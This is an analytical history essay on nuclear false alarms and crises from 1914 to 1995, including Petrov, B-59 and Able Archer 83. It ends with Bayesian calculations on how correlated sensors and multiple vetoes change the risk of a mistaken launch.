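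The same fault caused another alarm on 6 June. Crews at SAC started their engines again, but NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the warning. The alarm did not escalate to a threat assessment conference this time, and the president's aircraft stayed where it was, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). SAC ended its alert after seventeen minutes.

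The 3 a.m. telephone call to Brzezinski probably took place in June 1980. Robert Gates, who had worked on the National Security Council staff, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski waited for confirmation before calling Carter. A minute before he planned to call, Odom told him that other warning systems showed nothing. In 2012, the National Security Archive dated the incident to November 1979, which fits Gates's mention of exercise tapes. Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980, which fits the hour and the twos in the reported missile counts much better.

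Gates heard the story from Brzezinski himself, but Brown's reports to Carter and the White House fact sheet mention no such call. If it happened, Brzezinski delayed telling the president while he waited for confirmation, though he had no formal power to withhold the warning, and he also asked Odom to make sure that SAC was launching its bombers. That request would suggest that he thought the attack might be real.

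Brown was more worried in private than in public. On 7 June he told Carter that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that he considered the situation "very serious". Six days later, in *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) suggested telling the press that there was "no chance" of any irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer data. Both statements could be sincere, since he trusted the people more than the machines, but the difference between them shows why historians should not rely on official reassurances alone.

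### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Soviet warning satellites. The computer reported one American missile launch and then four more, with its highest reliability rating. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner a few weeks earlier, and relations with Washington were very bad. Since 1981 the KGB's "main objective" had been to avoid missing preparations for a nuclear strike, according to a speech published by the National Security Archive (2018). Yuri Andropov, who gave the speech as KGB chairman, was leading the country by 1983.

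American missiles would have taken about half an hour to arrive, but Petrov had only a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He reported a false alarm. In interviews years later, he said he doubted the warning because nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he did not trust the new satellite system, and operators watching the satellite's pictures could not see any rocket exhaust. Ground radars had not confirmed the launches either, though missiles would not yet have been high enough to detect. He said he had never been certain and had put the odds that the warning was real at about even. Investigators later attributed the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

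Petrov had trained as an engineer and helped write the instructions for his post. He normally worked as an analyst and only occasionally served as duty officer. He knew how the software produced its warnings and how hastily the system had entered service, so he had reason to discount the reliability rating. He also thought his civilian education had helped, because his colleagues were career soldiers trained to give and obey orders. That is plausible, but nobody can know what another officer would have done after seeing the same warning of five launches.

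Petrov's position below the decision-makers probably also helped. He had to judge what the data showed, which he could treat as a technical question. Andropov would have had to decide whether to retaliate, and might have heard only that the satellites had detected an attack with the highest reliability.

Petrov's low position in the chain of command weakens the claim that he single-handedly saved the world. If he had confirmed the warning, it would have passed through the warning command and the General Staff before anyone could order a launch, and ground radars would soon have detected no missiles. By some accounts, the computer had already sent the alarm to higher headquarters, where officers were waiting for his assessment. Russia's mission to the United Nations argued in 2006, when Petrov received an award in New York, that no single person could have started or prevented a nuclear war,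 because a launch required confirmation from several systems.

Those checks might well have worked, but they would have had to work in the remaining minutes, while leaders who feared a surprise attack had a confirmed satellite warning in front of them. Because of Petrov's report, the checks were not tested under those conditions. His commanders first praised him and then reprimanded him for failing to keep his log properly, which gave other officers little encouragement to report doubts.

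### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Its path looked to Russian radar crews like that of a missile from an American submarine. Petrov had thought five missiles too few for an attack, but a single missile from those waters could have been the start of a larger attack, since an explosion high above Russia might blind the radars. Such a missile could reach Russian territory in about ten minutes.

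The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who conferred with his defence minister and the chief of the General Staff over the communication link in his nuclear briefcase. In a 1997 article in Scientific American, Blair and two colleagues wrote that officers decided about eight minutes after launch that the rocket was heading out to sea, only a few minutes before the deadline for a response. No published record shows that Yeltsin considered ordering a launch, though some retellings say he was minutes from doing so. He told reporters the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time, and he had a political reason to look in command, since his army was then fighting a badly managed war in Chechnya.

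Norway had notified Russia and other governments weeks before the alarm, but the notice, which contained the scientists' correct explanation, never reached the radar crews.

### By what authority they held back the alarms

| Alarm | Who doubted it | Their formal power | How far the alarm went |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1960 | Slemon | As acting commander, he could judge that there was no attack | NORAD's senior staff |
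| May 1967 | Solar forecasters | They could only advise | Bombers ready for take-off |
| October 1979 | The NMCC's duty officer | He ran the calls, but the procedure required him to make this one | Threat assessment conference |
| November 1979 | Officers at three command posts | NORAD's commander could dismiss the warning | Fighters and a command aircraft in the air |
| June 1980 | Officers at all the command posts | NORAD's commander could dismiss the warning; others controlled their own precautions | Bomber engines running and a command aircraft in the air |
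| September 1983 | Petrov | He could report a false alarm, and his superiors could overrule him | Warning headquarters, perhaps the General Staff |
| January 1995 | Russian officers tracking the rocket | They could advise the president | Yeltsin |

Of the people who doubted these warnings, only NORAD's commander and his deputy could end an alarm themselves. The others' doubts had an effect because a superior accepted them or because nobody demanded that the warning go further.

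None of the scientists had a veto. In 1967 the forecasters had influence because they worked in the same building as NORAD's commanders and already briefed them routinely. An Air Force specialist whom Knipp and colleagues quote complained that other agencies knew nothing about solar effects and made "uninformed decisions". In 1980 the computer specialists identified the chip only after the alarms were over, and even then they were not completely sure. The forecasters also knew too little to justify a veto, since they thought the sun was probably jamming the radars but could not rule out a simultaneous Soviet attack.

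### How close the alarms came to war

Hart and Goldwater concluded that "in no way" had the United States been close to nuclear war in June 1980. The defence consultant Huessy, in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report Debunking the Claim that False Warnings*, uses their report to argue that others have greatly exaggerated such dangers. On this view, redundant procedures prevented a launch, and it mattered little who was on duty. The November 1979 alarm supports this view best, because officers at several posts independently noticed the problem within about a minute, and if one had missed it, the others would still have raised it. After the 1980 alarms the Soviet news agency TASS claimed that the world had been "on the brink of a nuclear war", but none of the American alarms led to a missile attack conference.

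Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who studied the same alarms, is less reassured. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, officers might have reacted much more strongly if a false alarm had coincided with a real Soviet missile test or a serious crisis. He also thinks officials learned too little because they blamed a cheap chip or a careless individual instead of the design of the command system. Blair added that war plans from the late 1970s onwards made it easier to launch before anyone had confirmed an attack.

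The two governments could also have alarmed each other. In 1979 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the November alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In 1980 journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might set off a chain reaction if they saw American forces preparing. An official would not rule it out and could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

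Researchers can study only false alarms that ended well, because a nuclear war started by mistake might leave no archives or historians. Even without that problem, a handful of good outcomes proves little about how safe the procedures are. If eight alarms each had a one in ten chance of ending in a launch, there would still be a 43 per cent chance that all eight would end safely. The sceptics can answer that such a high failure rate should also have produced partial failures, such as missile crews receiving a launch order that someone then cancelled. The public record contains no such case from these alarms. That makes one in ten look far too high, but it cannot show how the same procedures would work in a severe crisis.

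People can also learn to doubt too readily. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after officers had dismissed the June data, and they asked whether the command posts could have handled a real attack that began with stray signals. Brown wanted to make sure that repeated false alarms did not lead anyone to ignore a real one. If false alarms had that effect, the quick scepticism that helped in 1979 and 1980 would have been dangerous in a real attack. The officers checked the sensors directly, which was their best protection against both believing a false alarm and dismissing a real one.

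### What changed afterwards

Engineers responded to the 1960 alarm by making the radars reject echoes from the moon. Within months of the 1967 solar storm, the Air Force set up a section to forecast disturbances in the upper atmosphere, and soon expanded its solar forecasting. Solar activity still interferes with radar. In July 2002, after a solar flare, forecasters warned a military space unit, and staff at a radar site confirmed that the radar had registered several incoming objects that did not exist.

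After November 1979 the Pentagon banned staff from connecting the test computer to the live system without warning everyone concerned. It also paid for a separate test site, which NORAD had requested earlier but could not get for lack of money. After June 1980 NORAD stopped sending routine messages in the same format as an attack warning, and it added checks on outgoing messages and a display of what the other command posts were receiving. The posts kept open a telephone line known as "Voice Tell" so that staff could immediately contradict a false display. Another new rule required NORAD's commander to determine that the country was under attack before anyone could go beyond basic precautions. This rule came closest to giving someone a recognised power to delay, whereas most of the other changes corrected a particular fault.

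GAO, the congressional audit office, wrote in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that it expected the new checks to prevent a repeat of the June alarms. It also blamed poor management for years of delay in replacing the computers. In 1985, GAO testified to Congress that false events "have not stopped" and that better equipment would not be ready until 1992 at the earliest.

Soviet engineers reportedly began to cross-check the satellites Petrov had relied on with one in a different orbit. After the 1995 alarm, Russia and the United States agreed to build a joint centre in Moscow for sharing data on missile launches, but it never opened.

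Several records could narrow the dispute. NORAD's review board finished its report on the November 1979 alarm in February 1980, and recordings or transcripts of that year's conferences would show who raised doubts first and whether anyone argued for stronger action. Logs from the bomber bases could show how far crews went in 1967. For 1983 and 1995, historians need the Soviet investigators' report on Petrov's alarm and the General Staff's record of what Yeltsin heard and when. They also need to know about the ordinary alarms that never made the news. NORAD estimated that its computers or communications equipment produced a false message two or three times a year, but it kept no records of them before June 1980.

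## Crises in which leaders or commanders tried to delay: 1914, 1962 and 1983

In July 1914, October 1962 and November 1983, the opposing forces were real, so people who wanted to hold back a response could not prove that waiting was safe. In a false alarm, by contrast, someone can check the sensors and find that nothing is happening. Some of the people who wanted to wait had the authority to delay, while others could only advise it. In Cuba, two Soviet generals fired despite orders to wait.

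### The tsar's cancelled mobilisation, 1914

Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July 1914. Russia, Serbia's protector, then had to decide whether to mobilise, which meant calling up reservists and moving the army to the frontiers by rail. A partial mobilisation would prepare for war with Austria-Hungary alone, while a general one would also threaten Germany, Austria-Hungary's ally. Only Tsar Nicholas II could order either.

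By the evening of 29 July 1914, Tsar Nicholas II had approved general mobilisation, and General Sergei Dobrorolsky was at the main telegraph office in St Petersburg to send the order. At about half past nine the chief of the general staff, Nikolai Yanushkevich, telephoned to stop him. Nicholas had received a conciliatory telegram from his cousin, the German emperor Wilhelm II, and now wanted only a partial mobilisation, and the staff obeyed at once.

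The delay lasted less than a day. On 30 July Yanushkevich and the war minister begged Nicholas by telephone to restore the order for general mobilization, and he refused. The foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, then argued with Nicholas in person until the tsar gave way at about four in the afternoon. Yanushkevich had told Sazonov that once he had the order, he would smash his telephone so that nobody could reach him to cancel it again. Germany demanded on 31 July that Russia stop mobilizing, and declared war the next day.

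Nicholas kept his authority throughout, but the railway timetables made it hard to use. Russian planners had prepared in detail only for a war against Germany and Austria-Hungary together. The staff would have had to improvise a partial mobilisation, which would have tied up trains and reservists needed for the general plan and made a later switch to it slow and confused. Russia also took much longer than Germany to assemble its army, so each day of waiting seemed to put it further behind. Nicholas had no independent way to check what his generals told him. On 31 July he telegraphed Wilhelm that stopping the preparations was technically impossible, but promised that his troops would not provoke anyone while talks continued.

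That promise did little to reassure the German generals. They planned to defeat France first, while Russia was still assembling its army, so Russian mobilisation would have ruined the plan even if the army then stayed at home. Ford had this race in mind when he warned about de-alerted nuclear forces.

Wilhelm ran into the same difficulty on 1 August, when a misleading report from London suggested that France might stay out of the war. He told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men, though a German railway general, Hermann von Staab, later wrote a book arguing that it could have been done. Wilhelm halted the advance into Luxembourg, but a small detachment had already crossed the border, and a second party had to drive after it to explain the mistake. When the report turned out to be wrong,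 he let Moltke go ahead.

Both rulers could stop their armies for a few hours, but their staffs had not written the plans they needed to wait longer.

### The U-2 over Cuba, 1962

On 22 October 1962 President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba to make the Soviet Union remove its nuclear missiles from the island. The next day he and his advisers agreed that if an anti-aircraft missile brought down one of the U-2 spy planes flying over Cuba, American aircraft would attack the missile site responsible. If nobody could reach Kennedy, the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, could order the attack, provided it was clear that hostile fire had caused the loss.

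A Soviet missile destroyed a U-2 on 27 October and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. The historian Serhii Plokhy writes in Air & Space Forces Magazine that the news reached the White House during a meeting. Kennedy called it an escalation and asked how it fitted with a message he had just received from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. McNamara said he did not know how to interpret it. The Joint Chiefs discussed retaliation the same day, according to a State Department list of documents. The White House decided against it, according to The Cipher Brief. Kennedy put off any attack until at least the next day and secretly offered to remove American missiles from Turkey if Khrushchev removed his from Cuba.

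Kennedy improvised this delay, departing from a plan he had approved four days earlier. Delaying was easier than it would be with a nuclear response, because the missile site could still be attacked the next morning. Kennedy was also available, so the attack needed his approval. If he had been out of reach, McNamara would have had clear evidence of hostile fire and permission to attack.

Kennedy and McNamara also wrongly assumed that Moscow had decided to shoot the plane down. General Issa Pliyev, the Soviet commander in Cuba, expected an American invasion. On 26 October he told Moscow that he would use all his air defences if American aircraft attacked his sites. The next morning he ordered his troops to fire only if the enemy attacked them directly. Soviet radar detected Anderson's plane soon afterwards. The plane photographed missile sites for more than an hour while local commanders demanded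 permission to fire.

Pliyev, who had kidney disease and had been up all night, was resting. Two of his deputies, Stepan Grechko and Leonid Garbuz, were at headquarters, and both knew he had forbidden anyone to fire without his direct order. A radar operator said the plane would be back near the American base at Guantánamo in five minutes. Grechko decided to shoot it down. "I guess we'll both answer for it," he told Garbuz. The plane then disappeared from the radar for a few minutes, but Grechko's order to fire stood, and the crew fired when the plane reappeared.

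The two generals feared that if they waited, Washington would have the photographs within hours and could use them to plan an air strike. The defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, gave Khrushchev the same reason in his report on the incident. He hardly punished anyone. In *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV* (Malinovsky, 1962), he told Pliyev, code-named PAVLOV, that he had been "too hasty". Two and a half hours later Malinovsky forbade him to send up fighters, in addition to an order not to use the anti-aircraft missiles.

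According to an aide, Khrushchev was seriously alarmed that a middle-ranking commander had fired. Plokhy argues that this fear of losing control helped persuade Khrushchev to accept Kennedy's offer. If so, Grechko's disobedience helped end the crisis, but it could have started a war, and the outcome does not show that he was right to fire.

### Moscow's limits on General Pliyev

Pliyev also had nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations* (Kramer, 1995) describes a draft order of 8 September that would have let him use such weapons if he lost contact with Moscow. Nobody signed the order, which resembled the American pre-delegation of the time. In November Malinovsky ordered Pliyev to send home 98 of the weapons: six bombs, twelve warheads for short-range Luna rockets and eighty for cruise missiles.

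On 27 October Malinovsky told Pliyev that he "categorically" confirmed a ban on using any nuclear weapon without orders from Moscow. Kramer dates the cables containing the ban to 22 and 25 October. The dates need not conflict, because the word "confirm" suggests that the 27 October telegram repeated an existing rule. That telegram is marked 16:30. If that was Moscow time, Malinovsky sent it nearly two hours before the missile hit Anderson's plane, so he cannot have been reacting to the shootdown.

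The ban on firing nuclear weapons held, but the Americans never invaded, so it was never tested under attack. The telegram mentions no locks or codes on the weapons. Pliyev's deputies broke another firing ban that same day, so there is reason to doubt that his officers would have obeyed this one while American troops were landing. Firing a nuclear weapon would have taken them longer than firing an anti-aircraft missile already on its launcher, which would at least have given someone else a chance to object.

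### What happened aboard submarine B-59

The Americans did not know that four Soviet submarines heading for Cuba each carried one nuclear torpedo. On 27 October 1962, American ships and aircraft trapped one of them, B-59, and dropped small explosive charges as a signal to surface. The temperature inside was 45 to 50 degrees Celsius, and men were fainting from the bad air. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow.

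*Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)* gives the best-known account. Orlov, who led the submarine's radio intercept team, remembers Savitsky shouting that war might already have started and ordering the nuclear torpedo made ready. Savitsky then consulted Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and Ivan Maslennikov, a political officer, and decided to surface. Orlov does not describe a vote or say that Savitsky needed their agreement.

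Two other men from B-59 remember this order, but one of them, the torpedo officer Anatoly Leonenko, also describes a second, more dangerous moment on the surface. In his account, which Peace News summarises from Plokhy's book *Nuclear Folly*, an American patrol plane flew over with a searchlight, firing close to the submarine. Savitsky thought he was under attack, went below and ordered the nuclear torpedo prepared. The signals officer, still carrying his lamp, got stuck in the conning tower behind him. Arkhipov, also still up there, saw the American destroyer *Cony* signalling an apology and shouted to Savitsky to stop.

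Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, told a similar story to the National Security Archive in 2012. In his version the signals officer blocked Savitsky's way down the stairway and the order never reached the torpedo crew, whereas in Leonenko's version the crew had already begun to prepare the torpedo. The Archive points out that neither man saw the exchange on the conning tower.

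Arkhipov was an eyewitness, but his account, *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1997), leaves out his own part and mentions nuclear weapons only when he complains about a newspaper headline. He says the plane's searchlights blinded the captain, Savitsky, who could see only after his eyes recovered that the plane was firing past the submarine. Arkhipov adds that if Savitsky had dived on instinct, nobody would have asked whether the plane had been shooting at the submarine or around it.

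Drent (2003), in *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea*, doubts that there was any gunfire, because the American carrier's Tracker aircraft had no machine guns. But the plane in Leonenko's account was a Neptune, not a Tracker. A signaller on the *Cony* remembered it dropping incendiary devices to trigger its camera, and the Soviet officers may have mistaken some of the flashes for gunfire.

The accounts also disagree about who had to consent before the crew could fire the torpedo. National Geographic's *You (and almost everyone you know) owe your life to this man* gives the usual version, in which all three senior officers had to agree, but warns that the details are controversial. Other evidence points to different rules:

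- Aleksandr Mozgovoi, a Russian journalist who interviewed seventeen veteran submariners, reports that only a special order from the defence minister could release the nuclear torpedo, according to Drent.
- The captains had oral instructions to use it if the Americans attacked and holed the submarine, according to the National Security Archive (2012). Ketov remembered such instructions too, and The Maritime Executive's *Cuban Missile Crisis When Soviet Subs Nearly Used Nuclear Arms* adds that a designated officer held the torpedo's keys.
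- On another of the submarines, B-130, the officer guarding the torpedo said he could not arm it without permission from headquarters (so Burr and Blanton (2002), in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, report).

A written ban and an oral permission could both have existed, which would have left a captain who was out of contact to choose between them. None of these accounts quotes a written rule requiring three officers to consent. Arkhipov quotes the captain's battle instructions, but only the part about conventional weapons. If no such consent was required, Arkhipov had no veto, and he stopped Savitsky because he was a respected senior officer who could see something the captain had missed.

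Savitsky may also not have known what the explosions meant. Washington had described its signals to the Soviet government. Drent writes that Moscow passed the description to the submarines and that Savitsky received it, but the surviving captains said they never received it. Even if Savitsky had the description, the charges may have sounded like an attack. John Peterson, an American officer who took part in the hunt, later accepted that they might have sounded very different to the submarine crews.

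### General Perroots and Able Archer, 1983

Able Archer was an annual exercise in which NATO headquarters practised ordering the use of nuclear weapons. In November 1983, a few weeks after Petrov's false alarm, it included new message formats and simulated a gradual rise from normal readiness to full alert, where the forces in earlier years' scenarios had started. In an analysis written soon afterwards, the Soviet General Staff complained that NATO's exercises that year were hard to distinguish from preparations for a large attack.

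American intelligence intercepted signs that the Soviet 4th Air Army had gone on alert, with "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons", according to documents published by the National Security Archive. General Leonard Perroots was in charge of intelligence for the US Air Forces in Europe. His commander, General Billy Minter, asked him whether to raise the alert level of real American forces. Perroots advised him to keep watching instead, and Minter agreed.

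In 1989, shortly before he retired, Perroots sent senior officials a letter about the episode, which led the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board to investigate. After more than 75 interviews, the board concluded that the United States might have put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive's *General Leonard H. Perroots, who deescalated risk of nuclear war* (2017) recounts that the board praised Perroots's decision but called it "fortuitous, if ill-informed". Audacy's *Newly declassified documents reveal the training exercise that nearly triggered World War III* quotes the board's finding that the officers had acted "out of instinct, not informed guidance".

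Perroots admitted in his letter that he was not sure what he would have advised if he had known what he learned later. He may have held back because he had too little information, unlike Arkhipov, who held back because he had better information than his captain. Knowing more about the Soviet alert might have persuaded Perroots to recommend an American one. Two senior CIA officials thought that another officer in his place might have done so, with "serious escalatory consequences". Waiting was also risky, because a Soviet attack would have caught American aircraft at a lower state of readiness.

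Historians disagree about how dangerous the Able Archer 83 exercise was. Simon Miles, who has worked in the archives of former Warsaw Pact states, argues that Soviet and allied observers followed it calmly and that the Soviet programme for predicting a Western attack was far from ready. A CIA review in 1984 also played down the danger. But Jones (2017), in *Able Archer 83 less frightening than many have claimed*, points out to another sceptic that many of the Soviet measures are still blacked out in the board's report.

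The evidence that some Soviet air units went on an unusual alert is fairly strong, because even the CIA officials who answered Perroots accepted it. The evidence that leaders in Moscow were close to ordering a strike is much weaker. The board wrote only that "at least some Soviet forces" appeared to be preparing to pre-empt or counter a NATO attack. If Miles is right, Perroots probably prevented a tense exchange of alerts rather than a war.

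### When people managed to wait

| Decision | Who held the power to delay | What they knew | Planned or improvised | Did subordinates obey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian mobilisation, 1914 | The tsar | Germany was still talking; his generals said a partial mobilisation would not work | Improvised | Yes, but they pressed him until he gave way |
| Retaliation for the U-2, 1962 | Kennedy | A Soviet missile had hit the plane; he did not know that Moscow had not ordered it | Improvised, against an agreed plan | Yes |
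| Firing at the U-2, 1962 | Pliyev | His deputies knew the plane was photographing their missiles | Planned, by standing order | No |
| Nuclear weapons in Cuba, 1962 | Moscow | An American invasion seemed likely | Planned | Yes, though nobody invaded |
| B-59's torpedo, 1962 | Disputed | Savitsky had no news from Moscow; Arkhipov saw the American signal | Improvised | Yes, by most accounts |
| American alert in Europe, 1983 | Minter, on Perroots's advice | Some Soviet air units had gone on alert | Improvised | Yes |

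In both cases where the delay broke down, someone believed that waiting a little longer would lose him an advantage he could not get back. Grechko thought he had five minutes before the plane escaped with its photographs, and the Russian generals thought they were losing days to Germany. Kennedy and Minter could wait overnight and reconsider. A president who expects to lose the silo missiles within minutes would face the same pressure as Grechko, with far more to lose. B-59 is a partial exception because Savitsky felt he had no time at all, yet there was still a delay, which may have depended on a man being stuck in a stairway.

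The improvised delays did better than the planned ones, but this does not mean that governments should rely on improvisation. Historians study these crises because they ended in a world war or seemed to come close to one. They know far less about ordinary cases in which an officer followed an order to wait and nothing happened. Three crises cannot show how often delay prevents a war, or how often it lets an enemy strike first. Nor can anyone know how these crises would have ended if people had chosen differently. War might still have come a week later in 1914 if Nicholas had held out, and the crisis of 1983 might have passed even if Minter had raised the alert. None of these leaders or commanders had to decide while nuclear missiles appeared to be in flight.

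Some of the factual disputes could still be settled. The Russian navy's classified records of the submarine mission, known as Operation Kama, may contain the rules for the nuclear torpedoes. For 1983, the most useful papers would be the 4th Air Army's own orders, the blacked-out parts of the advisory board's report and a British intelligence assessment that was still secret in 2017. Access became worse in 2025, when the State Department removed fifteen pages about Able Archer, including Perroots's letter, from its published history of American foreign policy. Courts had already let the CIA withhold the original letter. The National Security Archive had kept copies of the pages and published them again. Part of the record for 1914 is permanently lost because an air raid on Potsdam in April 1945 burned most of the Prussian army's archive.

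## What waiting and extra checks do to the risk of error

The false alarms and crises on record are too few to show how often a warning will be right. Probability theory can show how much a second sensor, a few more minutes or another person's consent should change a decision, given an assumption about how reliable each one is, but it cannot show how often warnings are right.

### How a second sensor changes the odds

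Bayes' rule gives the chance that an attack is under way once a signal has arrived. If A stands for an attack, N for no attack and S for the signal, then:

P(A given S) = P(S given A) × P(A) ÷ P(S)

P(N given S) = P(S given N) × P(N) ÷ P(S)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels P(S) and leaves the rule in its odds form:

odds of attack after the signal = odds before it × (P(S given A) ÷ P(S given N))

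The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often the signal appears during an attack than when there is none. If a second sensor's errors are independent of the first's, the second sensor's ratio multiplies the odds again.

Suppose the chance of an attack, before any signal, is 1 in 100,000. A satellite detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false signal 1 per cent of the time. A radar also detects 99 per cent of attacks but gives a false signal only 0.1 per cent of the time. On 100,000 such occasions there would be about one attack and 1,000 false satellite signals, so a satellite signal alone would mean about a 0.1 per cent chance of attack. The radar would almost certainly confirm the real attack, but it would also confirm about one of the 1,000 false signals, so the chance of attack after both signals would be about 50 per cent.

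Even when both of these very good sensors signal an attack, there is only about a 50 per cent chance that it is real, because attacks are so rare. In a crisis, when the chance of an attack before any warning might be 1 in 1,000, the same two signals would raise it to 99 per cent.

| Evidence (hypothetical sensors) | Chance of attack in calm times | Chance of attack in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Before any signal | 0.001% | 0.1% |
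| Satellite signal only | 0.1% | 9% |
| Satellite signal, then nothing on the radar | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| Satellite and radar, independent errors | 50% | 99% |
| Satellite and radar, shared fault | 0.2% | 17% |

Waiting for the radar is most valuable in a crisis. A president with only the satellite signal faces a 9 per cent chance of attack, which is too high to ignore but far too low to justify a launch. A few minutes later, if the radar has had time to detect a missile, its result will either raise that chance to 99 per cent or lower it to 0.1 per cent.

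The answer depends heavily on the chance of attack before either signal arrives, which nobody knows. Both signals together would raise a chance of 1 in a million to 9 per cent, and a chance of 1 in 10,000 to 91 per cent. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a Stanford paper, separates doubt about whether an attack is happening from doubt about the probabilities. It asks how much the second kind of doubt should matter when a mistake could mean an accidental nuclear attack.

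### How sure a leader should be

A leader also needs to decide how likely an attack must be before a launch makes sense. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* recommends a likelihood-ratio test for decisions about war. In its general form, this kind of test weighs the odds of an attack against the harm each mistake would do. If a mistaken launch would be 20 times as bad as a late response to a real attack, the president should launch only when the odds of an attack exceed 20 to 1, which is a probability of about 95 per cent. With warnings from the two hypothetical sensors, the probability would be far below that threshold in calm times but above it in a crisis.

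This threshold depends on how many weapons would survive an attack. If hundreds of warheads would survive, responding late does relatively little harm, and a mistaken launch might be 200 times as bad as a late response. Even the crisis odds, about 98 to 1, would then be too low to justify launching. If waiting might make any response impossible, the threshold falls, and launching sooner is easier to defend.

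Intelligence analysts face a similar choice before an attack begins. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016) use Pearl Harbor to study whether an analyst should alert a leader at once or wait to learn more. The analyst has to account for correlation between signals, because a second report can add little information when it is correlated with the first.

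### When two sensors make the same mistake

The radar's likelihood ratio of 990 holds only if the radar is no more likely to give a false signal when the satellite has given one. If a shared fault makes the radar confirm about half of the satellite's false signals, the ratio falls to 2, and in calm times the chance of attack after both signals is 0.2 per cent instead of 50.

Even if only 1 per cent of the satellite's false signals came from a fault that also affected the radar, the radar's ratio would fall to about 90 and the chance of attack in calm times to 8 per cent. Engineers could test each sensor separately for years without noticing the fault, because neither would give more false signals than before. To detect it, they would have to count how often both sensors were wrong at once.

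AI that fuses the two feeds could introduce such a fault. If the software made the radar appear to confirm half of the satellite's false signals, but calculated its confidence as though the two sensors were independent, it would display 99 per cent in a crisis when the correct figure was 17 per cent. Officers would do better to count a fused result as one sensor until someone had read the radar data separately.

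Agreement between sensors also gives little protection when the rocket is real but harmless. A research rocket or a test missile produces both heat and a radar track, so the satellite and the radar can both work correctly and still support a false alarm. A third sensor of the same kind would not help, because officers need information about the rocket's path or purpose, such as the launch notice that never reached the Russian radar crews in 1995.

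Intelligence about a rival's intentions can cause a subtler error. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Appendix and Supplement to "Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War"*, quote Blair's finding that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive indications from any two were enough for high confidence. In the hypothetical example, satellite and radar signals together made an attack 50 per cent likely without any such intelligence. A satellite signal combined with intelligence that raised the chance of attack from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 would make an attack only 9 per cent likely. Blair also found that in a nuclear crisis NORAD would count the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, although a fault or a solar storm can also cause such a loss.

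### Adding people who can say no

In another hypothetical case, several people must consent to a response, and each independently stops a false one half the time and a real one 10 per cent of the time. With one person, 50 per cent of false responses and 90 per cent of real ones proceed. Each additional person multiplies the false share by 0.5 and the real share by 0.9.

| People who can each block a response | False responses that proceed | Real responses that proceed |
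|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 25% | 81% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 73% |
| 4 | 6% | 66% |

Each additional person with a veto helps less than the one before. If false and real responses were equally common, the first person would stop five false responses for every real one blocked, while the third would stop only about 1.5. A fourth would block slightly more real responses than false ones. But if nearly all warnings are false, as in the calm example with a shared fault, even a fourth veto would prevent far more mistakes than it caused.

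Independence matters as much for people as it does for sensors. If three people always reached the same judgement, the second and third would change nothing, and 50 per cent of false responses and 90 per cent of real ones would proceed. If they judged alike half the time and independently otherwise, the figures would be 31 and 81 per cent. Correlated vetoes therefore stop fewer false responses, but also fewer real ones.

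Most consent proposals would add people who hear the same briefing as the president, so their judgements would probably be closely correlated. The voting rule matters too. If two of the three independent people had to object to stop a response, 97 per cent of real responses would proceed, compared with 73 per cent if any one of them could block it. But half of the false responses would also proceed, the same share as if only one person held a veto.

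### How often the American system raised alarms

The best public figures come from NORAD. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, gives the number of conferences NORAD officers held each year.

| Year | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
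| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Totals for false alarms vary widely depending on which types of conference writers count. *Let's go No-LOW* cites a claim by the Center for Defense Information, a research group, that the warning systems produced 20,784 "false indications" of attack from 1977 to 1984. That is apparently the number of routine conferences, of which there were 17,796 in the first seven years. Officers held many of these for reasons such as a change to a sensor, and Marsh does not count them as false alarms. Over the same seven years, there were 999 conferences on possible threats and only six threat assessment conferences.

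Conferences on possible threats became six times as common between 1977 and 1983, but the danger did not necessarily grow. Marsh attributes the increase to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for holding a conference. Procedures also affected the number of threat assessment conferences, which were counted separately. By 1985, she writes, NORAD would probably have stopped the process if a sensor site reported nothing, so a computer fault that led to such a conference in 1980 might not have done so later.

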